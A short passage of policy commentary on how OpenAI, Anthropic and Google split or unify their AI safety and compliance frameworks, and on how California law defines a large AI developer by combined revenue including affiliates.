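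A company can also choose which of its promises the law will enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, sets out how the company complies with California and European Union law. It allows but does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts, and it omits the three conditions on relaxing safeguards to match a rival. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Google has kept to a single framework, a choice the GovAI post tentatively welcomes. Google therefore has less opportunity to make a bold promise in one document and a cautious one in another, but its promises are vague enough that a court might struggle to find a violation.

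The California law defines a large developer by the combined annual revenue of a company and its affiliates, with a threshold of $500 million. A rich parent therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its lab into a small subsidiary, as it might try to avoid a claim for damages.
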